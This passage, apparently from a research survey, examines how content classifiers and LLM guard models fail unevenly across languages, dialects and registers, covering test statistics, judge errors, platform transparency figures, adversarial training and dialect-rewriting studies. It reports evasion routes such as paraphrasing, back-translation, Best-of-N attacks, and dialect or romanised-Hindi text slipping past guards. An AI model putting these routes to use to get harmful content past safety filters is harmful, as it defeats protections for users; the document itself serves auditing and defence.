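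If every text appears in both a formal and a casual version, a permutation test should swap results only between the two versions of the same text. Hard texts then count equally on both sides, so the test can detect a smaller effect of register.

Sabadin and colleagues applied the permutation test to guard models in eleven languages. PolyGuard's false-positive rates differed by 12.3 points across the languages, when chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6, but its miss rates on implicit hate differed by 39.3 points, when the gap expected by chance was 12.7. Without the test, a reader could have taken both gaps for real.

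### How many texts a test needs

If a classifier's usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 independent texts per variety to have an 80% chance of detecting one variety whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 texts per variety. According to Sabadin and colleagues, these numbers are roughly the same whether the test compares 5, 10 or 20 varieties.

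The requirement applies to every rate the researchers want to compare, so a test of ten dialects in four harm categories, with both harmful and harmless texts, needs 10 × 4 × 2 × 200 = 16,000 texts to find 10-point shortfalls. Few test sets are that large. Marx and Dunaiski's comparison of five languages used fewer than fifty prompts. If five varieties all had a true rate of 10% and each were tested on 50 independent cases, the highest and lowest measured rates would differ by an average of 9.7 points by chance.

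The same noise hampers someone who probes a classifier for its weakest subgroup. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of harmful texts in one of ten forms and 10% in the other nine, and an attacker tries 20 messages in each. A binomial calculation, with ties broken at random, gives the attacker a 45% chance of picking the right form, and the classifier will have flagged about 178 of the 200 messages. If all ten forms had the same 10% miss rate, the one that looked weakest would show a rate of about 21% on average, twice its true value. Only someone who has downloaded the classifier can safely repeat the test until the noise is negligible.

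Published attack results can be inflated in the same way. A study that tries many forms and reports the most successful one usually overstates that form's success, because it ranked first partly by chance. Measuring the chosen form again on new texts removes this bias.

### What the gap compares

A gap too large to be chance still needs interpretation. Naturally occurring texts show how often people's actual messages pass, which matters for judging who is protected, but a gap between two sets of them may come from subject matter as well as dialect. A paired test rules out subject matter as the cause, but it uses texts that perhaps nobody would have written. In the notation used earlier, naturally occurring texts give m(B) − m(A), and a paired test gives m(A→B) − m(A).

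Translation raises a similar problem. Machine translation lets researchers produce the same prompts in dozens of languages cheaply, but the result can be stiff or wrong, and the test then measures how the classifier handles translated text. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or validate the cases. They acknowledge that the native-written sets they used cover the same kinds of statement in every language but are not translations of each other, so a difference between languages may partly reflect how the cases were written. Translated text is the right material for estimating what an attacker using machine translation would gain, while native text is better for estimating how well a community is protected.

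Rewriting can also change whether a text is harmful. If researchers keep the original labels, they count it as a miss when the classifier correctly passes a text that has become harmless. Suppose a classifier misses 20% of harmful texts, whether original or rewritten, but 10 of 100 rewritten texts have lost their harmful meaning. It misses 18 of the 90 that are still harmful and correctly passes the 10 harmless ones, which makes 28 apparent misses. The apparent gap of 8 points comes entirely from the old labels. To correct this, researchers can have people who know the language or dialect relabel the rewritten texts, ideally without seeing the originals.

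The last choice is between error rates at a fixed threshold and a measure of ranking such as the AUC. The miss rate at the operator's actual threshold determines whether there is an evasion route, and the AUC helps to explain why a gap exists. If the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones equally well in two subgroups but scores everything lower in one of them, a separate threshold for that subgroup could close the gap. If the ranking itself is poor, a lower threshold only exchanges misses for false positives. Sabadin and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score on harmless texts was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Its ranking was weak in both languages, so adjusting the thresholds would have changed the kind of error without making the classifier much better at recognising hate.

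### Errors by the judge

In tests of chatbots, researchers must also decide whether each answer was harmful. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a language model acts as the judge. If s is the true share of successful attacks, d the share of successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured success rate is

s × d + (1 − s) × f.

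If the judge counts the same share of successful attacks (d) and the same share of failed attacks (f) as successes in two subgroups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (d − f), so an imperfect judge makes a real gap look smaller. If either rate differs between the subgroups, the judge can create a gap where none exists. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in both formal and casual English, and the judge recognises 90% of successes in each. If it wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes in formal English and 20% in casual English, the measured success rates are 13.5% and 27%. A larger sample or a permutation test would only make this false gap look more certain, because the judge's error is systematic.

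*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how unreliable such judges can be. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four openly available chatbots and selected answers that one automatic judge considered harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and considered 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22% (the paper's text gives the harmful share as 78%, but its counts imply the reverse). The automatic judge was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the successes it reported in this sample.

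The researchers also tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless. These judges were only slightly more accurate than chance, and changing the threshold did not help much. They often agreed on answers that all of them got wrong, so a majority vote did not fix the errors. But one judge had already labelled every answer in this sample harmful. The sample therefore contained few plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and the judges would probably do better on the full set of answers.

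Judging errors changed which attack appeared strongest. One method, called Best-of-N, tries each request up to 10,000 times and counts as successful if the judge flags any answer. With that many attempts, even a rare judging error becomes likely. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success among 1,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of reported successes that people confirmed, it had the lowest.

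This correction removes false successes but can't add back harmful answers that the first judge missed, because nobody labelled those. It also has to be made separately for each subgroup, because the judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the chatbot and the topic. A single correction for the whole test could leave or create a false gap between two topics.

### What platforms report

Outsiders rarely have access to a platform's classifiers, but European law requires platforms to publish some figures on their accuracy. Reports under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also give these indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States", under Article 42(2)(c) as reproduced in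 Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made standard templates compulsory from July 2025. The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The miss rates below are one minus each company's reported recall (detection rate).

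| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100.0% | 27.0% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99.0% | 13.0% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| TikTok | by country | 91.8% | 6.2% |
| Snapchat | by country | 84.0% | 5.0% |
| YouTube (user content) | by country | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Pinterest | none | 92.0% | 7.0% |

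The LinkedIn entry is uncertain because Trujillo and colleagues describe its figures as broken down by language in one passage and by country in another. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures because a post from Belgium, for example, may be in Dutch, French or German. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of its content.

Accuracy is almost useless for judging misses here. Facebook reported perfect accuracy, to four decimal places, and a miss rate of 48%. Both can be true if fewer than about one in 10,000 of the posts assessed were harmful. If YouTube's figures all describe the same content, a classifier that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate as YouTube's. But YouTube's detection rate of 0.15% is so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting, especially since the company reported a rate of 99.96% for advertisements.

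Even complete reports would leave out most of the subgroups that matter for evasion. The template covers only the EU's 24 official languages, so it omits Arabic and other languages that many residents use, and it doesn't break results down by dialect or register within a language.

The companies also calculate these figures themselves. Zornetta (2026) writes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations. She considers the audits required by Article 37 of the Act an important response to disclosures that outsiders can't verify. To assess a gap between languages, an auditor would need to know how many texts each rate is based on. With 24 languages, 100 texts in each and a true miss rate of 10% in all of them, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 11 points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

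## Unequal robustness to the same attack

A classifier can have the same miss rate in every subgroup and still be easier to fool in some of them. At a threshold of 0.5, it detects both a harmful comment that scores 0.52 and one that scores 0.98, but a much smaller alteration may get the first one past it. If a subgroup has many comments that score just above the threshold, the same attack will succeed more often there. The attacker doesn't change the text's dialect, register or topic, so this problem is separate from switching between subgroups. Most research on unequal robustness concerns images and sound, where the size of an alteration is easy to measure.

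### Distance from the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that get one verdict from those that get another. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call it robustness bias when one subgroup's inputs lie much closer to the boundary, or much farther from it, than other inputs do. Let d(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest point on the boundary, and let τ be the largest alteration an attacker can make. For a subgroup P,

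RB(P, τ) = | Pr(d(x) > τ, given x in P) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given x not in P) |,

where both probabilities count only inputs that the classifier gets right before any attack. An input with d(x) greater than τ is out of the attacker's reach.

In an invented example, a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful comments in each of two registers.

| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without an attack | 90 | 90 |
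| Caught and farther than τ from the boundary | 81 | 45 |
| Share of caught comments out of reach | 90% | 50% |
| Adversarial miss rate | 19% | 55% |

The robustness bias is 40 percentage points. The gap in miss rates grows from zero on ordinary text to 36 points under attack. An auditor who measured only ordinary miss rates would conclude that the classifier treats the two registers alike.

The formula pools all correctly classified inputs, but someone trying to evade a content classifier cares only about the harmful ones, so the example leaves out harmless comments. The result also depends on τ, because one subgroup may be less robust than another to small alterations but more robust to large ones. Nanda and colleagues therefore also compare subgroups over the whole range of τ.

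The distance to the boundary can be calculated exactly for a simple linear model but has to be estimated for a neural network. A successful attack gives an upper limit, because the boundary can be no farther away than the altered input. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives a probable lower limit. Nanda and colleagues checked both methods against exact distances for 151 groups of images. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing did so in 101. Guessing would be right in about 75, so the smoothing estimates are weak evidence about any single group.

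They then tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph, a task they consider flawed in itself. Photographs labelled "Black" were less robust than the rest on every network, and those labelled "Asian" were more robust. For some age groups, the direction of the bias changed from one network to another. Robustness bias therefore seems to come partly from the data and partly from the model, so an audit of one model is of little use for predicting the bias of another.

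### Why adversarial training helps some classes more

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier harder to fool. It looks for the model f that minimises

average of max L(f(x + δ), y), over all alterations δ no larger than ε,

where y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. At each step, the training program finds an alteration that makes the model do badly, and then adjusts the model to classify the altered input correctly.

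In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed that this protection can be very uneven. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally among ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range.

| Accuracy | "Automobile" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 98% | 89% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 0% | 0% |
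| Adversarial training, clean images | 93% | 65% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 67% | 17% |

Before adversarial training, the attack always succeeded against both classes, so they were equally vulnerable. Training made both more robust, but the gain was about four times as large for automobiles, and accuracy on clean images fell more for cats. This gap appeared even though the classes were the same size, so balancing a text filter's training data would not by itself rule out a similar result.

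Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two equally common classes, one tightly clustered and one spread out. An attacker can push every input towards the other class by ε, so minimising errors under attack is the same as minimising ordinary errors after moving the centres of the two classes closer together. With the centres closer, a boundary near the tight cluster would misclassify many of its inputs, so the boundary that makes the fewest errors overall moves away from the tight class and into the spread-out one.

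To see the size of the effect in one dimension, suppose the tight class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the attacker can move any input by 1.

| | Cut-off with fewest ordinary errors (−0.34) | Cut-off with fewest errors under attack (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Tight class, clean | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Spread-out class, clean | 12.1% | 18.9% |
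| Tight class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Spread-out class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Average, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

Choosing the cut-off to improve robustness lowers the average error under attack by just over 2 points but widens the gap from almost zero to 24 points.

Stronger adversarial training can lower a classifier's accuracy under attack on its weakest classes. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained a network at four strengths of adversarial training and tested each version with the same attack. From the weakest training to the strongest, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, while accuracy on cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Anyone choosing the version with the highest average would get the one least accurate on cats. These class results come from a fairly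 weak, one-step attack. Against a multi-step attack, the version with the weakest training averaged only 3.3% accuracy.

Some of the difference arises without adversarial training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found gaps between classes in normally trained models, which adversarial training tended to widen. The 9-point gap in clean accuracy between automobiles and cats before adversarial training fits this finding.

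All of these results compare classes, which are the labels a classifier chooses between. Dialects are a different kind of group, because a threat has the same correct label in every dialect. The argument about tight and spread-out classes therefore doesn't prove that adversarial training would widen a gap between dialects. It applies more directly to the labels "harmful" and "harmless". If harmful texts vary more than harmless ones, adversarial training could lower false positives and raise misses.

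### Equal accuracy and its cost in robustness

Some researchers worry that making a classifier equally accurate for every group will leave some groups easier to attack. The one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Moving the cut-off to −0.67 gives both classes an ordinary error rate of 9.1%, but it also brings the boundary closer to the tight class, whose error under attack rises from 25.5% to 36.9%. The spread-out class's error under attack falls to 20.2%, and the average for the two classes rises from 25.3% to 28.6%.

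The example assumes that the model can only move one cut-off along a fixed measurement, so any gain for one class is a loss for the other. A neural network can also learn new measurements and change the shape of its boundary. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both label every point correctly. The first leaves 70% of one group and 30% of the other within an attacker's reach, while the second leaves 30% of each, which removes the gap without reducing accuracy.

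Experiments on real images have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues gave the weaker classes more weight in training and trained the model against larger alterations to images in those classes.

| Error on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | With their remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, clean | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| Worst class, clean | 33.8% | 26.8% |
| Average, under attack | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Worst class, under attack | 82.7% | 69.5% |

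Accuracy on the worst class improved both with and without an attack, and the only loss was 1.5 points of average clean accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, all four error rates fell. But images from the worst CIFAR-10 class were still misclassified under attack more than two-thirds of the time.

Reweighting alone did less well. An older reweighting method that Xu and colleagues used for comparison cut the worst class's clean error to 28.3%, but raised the average error under attack to 58.2%. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, adjusting the class weights also reduced overall accuracy or robustness. Equality and robustness therefore conflict under some methods, but not all.

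Later work has changed the attacks used in training or the definition of fairness. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) trains the model on attacks that push inputs toward the classes it most often predicts by mistake. The paper reports that this improves accuracy on hard classes and maintains overall robustness.

Najjar and colleagues argued in 2025 that fully equal robustness is often unattainable. Two sisters look alike, so a face-recognition system will confuse them more easily than it confuses strangers, and forcing equality could mean protecting the strangers less. Their method instead penalises one-sided confusion, where attacked photographs of one person pass as a second person more often than the reverse. They report that in a test with ten celebrities, two of them sisters, the gap between the best- and worst-protected person was at least 41% smaller than with other methods.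 In the same test, two earlier fairness methods made confusion more one-sided than plain adversarial training did.

The test used about 30 photographs per person. If everyone's true accuracy under attack were 60%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 28 points between the highest and lowest of ten measured rates. Chance inflates the gaps for all the methods, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the size of any gap.

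The method would also need a different target for content classifiers. Because these classifiers give only two answers, symmetry would mean that attacks turn "harmful" into "harmless" as often as the reverse. A classifier could fully meet that condition and still be far easier to fool in one dialect than in another.

### Speech commands by accent, age and gender

Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023), in *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, studied groups of speakers who use the same words, a case closer to that of dialects. They trained 40 models on each of two collections to recognise single spoken words, using different combinations of adversarial training, added noise and changes to the network. AudioMNIST has 60 speakers saying digits, and the same speakers appear in training and testing. Common Voice has more varied speakers, and the models were tested on people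 they had not been trained on.

Each group of speakers received a robustness score, the area under its curve of accuracy against attack strength. The largest difference in scores between groups measured how unequal the protection was. Adversarial training was associated with more equal protection across accents and ages on AudioMNIST, but with less equal protection across accents, ages and genders on Common Voice, most strongly for age.

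The researchers suggest that adversarial training may help every group only when the speakers a model encounters in use resemble those in its training data. That would be a problem for moderation, where new writers arrive constantly, but the study can't establish it because AudioMNIST and Common Voice also differ in size, vocabulary and mix of speakers. After discarding models that were only guessing, the researchers calculated correlations across 25 models for AudioMNIST and 34 for Common Voice. These correlations don't show which accents or age groups lost protection.

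The study also tested defences that refuse any input resembling an attack. Neural rejection refuses recordings that look unlike the training data. The smoothing defence classifies many noisy copies of a recording and refuses it if the vote is too close. The test recordings contained no attacks, so every refusal was a mistake. The table shows the largest difference between groups in the rate of mistaken refusals on Common Voice, in percentage points averaged over thresholds.

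| Defence | Gender | Age | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural rejection | 1.4 | 10.1 | 27.3 |
| Smoothing, largest difference | 6.9 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Smoothing, smallest difference | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences under smoothing shrank as the number of noisy copies grew from 10 to 10,000, so Richards and colleagues recommend smoothing as the fairer defence. But smoothing's overall rate of mistaken refusals also fell, from 11.6% to 0.1%, which left little room for differences. The comparison does not include how many real attacks each defence stopped, so it can't show whether the more equal version was also secure.

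The amount of training data for an accent was almost unrelated to how often neural rejection wrongly refused speakers with that accent. A text filter that treated unusual wording as a sign of evasion could make the same mistake with people writing in their own dialect.

### Four moderation services

Achara and Chhabra tested altered text on the four closed moderation services described earlier. They either translated comments into German and back or had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase them. Neither method searched for a classifier's weak points, so both are milder than the attacks on images.

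The paper measures robustness as the change in the share of comments that a service flags. Back-translation changed this share by between 1.3 and 6.4 percentage points, and paraphrasing had a larger effect.

| Comments mentioning | OpenAI | Perspective | Google Cloud | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 20.1 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Ethnicity | 28.3 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| Disability | 21.4 | 11.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
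| Sexual orientation | 31.8 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 8.9 |

These numbers are net changes, so if 15% of comments go from flagged to passed and 5% go the other way, the reported change is 10 points. They also depend on how many comments a service flagged before the attack, since the flagged share can't fall far if it starts low. A high number therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high adversarial miss rate.

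On a separate set of political comments from Reddit, 65% of those that OpenAI's service had flagged passed after paraphrasing. However, the researchers read 100 paraphrased harmful comments from this set and judged that 16 were no longer harmful. If a similar share of the flagged comments became harmless and all of these passed, the service still missed about 58% of those that remained harmful.

The paper measures fairness in two ways. Demographic parity compares the share of comments flagged among those mentioning a majority group with the share among those mentioning other groups. Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison only among comments that a separate model rates as negative towards the group mentioned. OpenAI's service showed demographic parity differences of 13.2 points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. For comments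 that mentioned both gender and ethnicity, the ethnicity difference rose to 10.4 points and the gender difference fell to 3.5.

Neither measure accounts for whether a comment is actually harmful. If comments about one group contain more abuse, an accurate service will flag more of them and look less fair than one that flags at random. The paper therefore uses a random classifier as its fairness baseline. Google's service came close to that baseline but flagged far more comments than the other services.

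The study measures fairness and robustness separately. It shows that flagging rates differ between groups and that paraphrasing changes many verdicts, but it does not measure robustness bias, such as whether paraphrasing helped comments about gay people pass more often than comments about heterosexual people. The table compares topics, which the services flagged at different rates even before the attack.

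### From pixels and sound to words

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1% or add faint noise to a recording, but can't move a word 1% of the way towards another word. Counting changed words is a poor substitute for measuring the size of a change, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Without an agreed measure of how far apart two texts are, it is hard to say that two subgroups faced the same attack.

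An attacker who may replace three words can change 30% of a ten-word comment but only 5% of a sixty-word one. If casual comments are shorter, the classifier will look less robust in the casual register because of their length. Limiting the attacker to 10% of the words treats short and long comments more evenly, but the one word the attacker can replace in the ten-word comment may be the insult itself.

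The tool that alters the text can also distort the comparison. A program that knows synonyms only from standard English will find few replacements for dialect words, so its attacks will often fail or turn the text into standard English. The classifier would then look robust on the dialect even if a fluent speaker could easily evade it. Failed attacks are weak evidence of safety for images too, but the same search works on every photograph.

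The difference between catching a text and catching it by a wide margin does carry over, and it affects common fairness fixes. Suppose a classifier flags too many harmless comments in one dialect, and the operator raises the threshold for that dialect until its false-positive rate matches the others. Every harmful comment in the dialect is now closer to passing, including those the classifier still catches. Retraining the classifier to better separate harmful from harmless comments in that dialect could reduce this problem, because the operator would not have to raise the threshold as far.

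A direct test for text would start with harmful texts that the classifier catches in each subgroup, matched for length and subject. The researchers would make the same number of altered versions of each text, and people who know the dialect or register would discard versions that were no longer harmful or no longer belonged to the subgroup. Instead of the share within distance τ, the researchers would measure the share of original texts with at least one remaining version that the classifier misses. If reviewers discarded many more versions in one subgroup, the researchers would need to generate replacements until both subgroups had the same number of valid versions.

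## Dialects and under-served language varieties

Most studies of dialect run a simpler paired test than the one just described, without searching for changes that would get either version past the classifier. This measures how much switching dialect alone would help a writer evade the classifier, though switching sometimes makes the text more likely to be flagged.

### The same prompts in six varieties of English

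Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for text-to-image systems, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English. They then scored all 27,696 prompts with three content classifiers: NSFW-T, a small open-source toxicity classifier; LatentGuard, which flags a prompt if it is similar enough to a concept on a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

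The table gives each classifier's miss rate and then its false-positive rate, in per cent.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4 / 15.6 | 62.7 / 3.8 | 70.0 / 0.2 |
| African American | 11.9 / 32.4 | 47.6 / 8.1 | 73.1 / 0.1 |
| Chicano | 23.9 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 2.8 | 71.8 / 0.2 |
| Singaporean | 25.9 / 21.3 | 58.1 / 8.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 |
| Indian | 30.6 / 15.7 | 65.4 / 1.3 | 70.2 / 0.2 |
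| Jamaican | 26.8 / 8.0 | 58.3 / 6.5 | 74.6 / 0.2 |

Writing a harmful prompt in a dialect can make a classifier more likely to catch it. NSFW-T missed 28.4% of the harmful prompts in standard English but only 11.9% in African American English, so rewriting a prompt in that dialect cut its chance of passing by more than half. Compared with standard English, both NSFW-T and LatentGuard missed fewer harmful prompts in every variety except Indian English, where they missed between two and three more per hundred.

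The extra detection does not benefit speakers of African American English, because NSFW-T also flags more of their harmless prompts. Its detection rate in the dialect rose by 16.5 points and its false-positive rate by 16.8, so the classifier got no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its scores rose for both, much as if the operator had lowered the threshold for one group of speakers. A harmless description of a bedroom with an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. In Chicano English, the detection rate rose by 4.5 points and the false-positive rate by 28.2. In Jamaican English, false positives fell by about half.

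If the operator raised the threshold for African American English to reduce the over-flagging, the extra detection would go too.

OpenAI's service is the only one of the three that missed more harmful prompts in all five varieties than in standard English. Its detection rate fell most in Jamaican English, by 4.6 points, and in African American English, by 3.1. With more than two thousand pairs of prompts, either drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the service detected only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, so switching to Jamaican English would raise the number that pass from 70 to about 75 in every hundred. An operator who closed the gap completely would still let 70 through. The same 4.6-point drop would matter far more for a classifier that missed 5% of harmful prompts, because it would nearly double the number that pass.

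The low detection rate may be partly due to the choice of prompts. Of the 2,216 harmful prompts, 795 concern cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, and a general moderation service probably has no rule against many of these. If the service flagged none of the 795, it still caught only 47% of the rest, and the Jamaican loss grows to about 7 points.

Later checks can also reverse the effect. Kim and colleagues tested two guards inside an image generator, PromptGuard and Safe Latent Diffusion. According to one of their image classifiers, the rate at which harmful pictures got past these guards was about 9 and 12 points lower when the prompt was in Jamaican English. The generator also drew Jamaican prompts less faithfully, and some of the pictures were less graphic. A prompt in dialect that is slightly more likely to pass OpenAI's text check could therefore still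 be less likely overall to produce a harmful picture.

Kim and colleagues repeated part of the test in German and Arabic, using only OpenAI's service. Its detection rate fell from 31.9% in Standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, the largest drop they measured for this service, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False positives hardly changed in either language. The drop in detection is therefore not limited to English, but one service and two pairs of varieties are thin evidence for a general rule.

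### Dialect written by a language model

No native speaker wrote or checked these dialect prompts, and Kim and colleagues do not claim that they represent how any community writes. The study therefore measures m(A→B) − m(A), the gain from having a language model rewrite a message. It provides much weaker evidence about people who write in the dialect themselves, because a model's imitation may exaggerate some features of the dialect and leave out others.

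To check that the rewriting had kept the meaning, the researchers had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect prompt back into standard English. OpenAI's service gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict for 97.8% of the harmful prompts. The remaining 2.2% is larger than the drop in the service's detection rate for Chicano English (1.9 points) or Singaporean English (1.5 points). Small shifts in meaning could therefore account for part of those two drops, but they are a less likely explanation for the larger drops in other dialects.

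The ordering of the dialects may also partly reflect how much the rewriting changed each prompt. Kim and colleagues measured how similar each rewritten prompt was to its original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The harmful prompts averaged 0.97 in Indian English, 0.90 in both Chicano and Singaporean English, 0.81 in African American English and 0.70 in Jamaican English. The drop in detection by OpenAI's service followed the same order, from 0.2 points for Indian English to 4.6 for Jamaican English. GPT-5.4 barely altered the prompts when it wrote Indian English, so the near-zero drop there is unsurprising, and a heavier imitation of the dialect might have produced a larger one. Random misspellings that changed the text as much as the dialect rewrites also lowered the service's detection, though by less.

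GPT-5.4 also affected the sample by refusing to rewrite some prompts, because the researchers kept only prompts it had rewritten in all five varieties. Refusals were most common for sexually explicit and violent prompts, so the test provides the least evidence about some of the worst material.

Machine-generated dialect can also be out of date. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts who work on harmful content or language models for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Researchers who work on Kenyan Swahili told them that Google Translate handles older forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, better than current ones. A test built on such translations would measure a classifier's performance on forms that people no longer use.

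### Implicit hate in eleven languages

Native speakers wrote or validated the texts in the eleven-language test by Sabadin and colleagues. The harmful texts express hate implicitly, without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones resemble hate on the surface because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it, swear for emphasis or mention a minority. The texts are difficult by design, so the error rates are higher than they would be on ordinary posts.

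Five openly available systems classified the texts: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters) and the guard model PolyGuard. The table gives percentages. The Hindi texts are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online.

| | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
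| **Implicit hate missed** | | | | | |
| English | 60.7 | 42.1 | 15.0 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Eight other languages | 54.3–85.0 | 18.6–54.3 | 19.3–42.1 | 9.3–24.3 | 1.4–5.7 |
| Arabic | 100.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 15.9 |
| Romanised Hindi | 100.0 | 18.6 | 72.1 | 77.1 | 40.0 |
| **Harmless texts flagged** | | | | | |
| English | 52.7 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 26.2 | 60.7 |
| Eight other languages | 13.6–41.5 | 39.1–61.8 | 40.0–49.9 | 23.0–31.1 | 58.9–65.4 |
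| Arabic | 4.3 | 43.9 | 43.4 | 28.7 | 69.0 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.0 | 57.7 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 56.7 |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of implicit hate in English, 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in romanised Hindi. The gap of 68.6 points between English and romanised Hindi is nearly three times what chance would produce in these data. An operator who tested only in English would expect the model to catch more than nine in ten implicitly hateful statements, but it caught fewer than one in four in romanised Hindi.

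The larger model did better than the smaller one in nine languages and worse in the other two. Its miss rate was lower in English (8.6%, down from 15.0%) but higher in Arabic (63.4%, up from 49.7%). The AUC, which measures how well a model separates hateful texts from harmless ones, helps to explain the difference. It rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on average in the nine languages that improved, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54, close to guessing, in romanised Hindi. The larger model also flagged less text overall. In languages where it could separate the two kinds of text, this mostly removed false positives, but in Arabic it removed correct flags as well. The difference in AUC between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29.

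Individual native speakers could usually tell the hateful texts from the harmless ones. When they labelled the texts during the making of the test sets, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) was 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

#### Why false positives alone mislead

The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged 22.9% of hateful texts in romanised Hindi and 19.9% of harmless ones, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a text was hateful. The 19.9% false-positive rate was the lowest of the eleven languages because the model rarely flagged anything in romanised Hindi. A regulator who saw only the false-positive rates could wrongly conclude that the system treated speakers of romanised Hindi best.

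The keyword list is the extreme case. Its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, so they matched nothing written in Latin letters. The list missed all the hate but flagged no harmless text, so it would look perfect if judged only by false positives.

Fairness audits often focus on over-flagging, for good reason, since a false positive silences someone who has done nothing wrong. But an audit that measures only false positives can give its best score to the language in which the classifier misses the most harmful content. Security teams also couldn't use that audit to find these misses, which an evader would look for.

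False positives and false negatives don't always trade off. PolyGuard flagged more harmless texts in Arabic than in any other language, and it also missed more hate in Arabic than in any other except romanised Hindi.

#### What limits the comparison

All three guard models were used outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Hateful statements are often not requests, and a model trained to moderate hate speech might do better in every language. The mismatch does less to explain the differences between languages, because the models received the same kinds of statement in each.

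The Hindi results do not separate the effects of language and script, since there was no Devanagari version. Romanisation does not defeat every system. The toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the harmful romanised texts, though partly because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Shahid and colleagues report that the tools researchers use to collect posts often label romanised or mixed-language text as English. A platform that chose a classifier by detected language could make the same mistake and send romanised Hindi to an English model.

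These are also gaps between native texts, m(B) − m(A), so the 68.6 points do not measure the gain from rewriting an English message in romanised Hindi. The gaps most affect readers of Hindi and Arabic, because the model leaves them exposed to abuse from people who write in those languages anyway.

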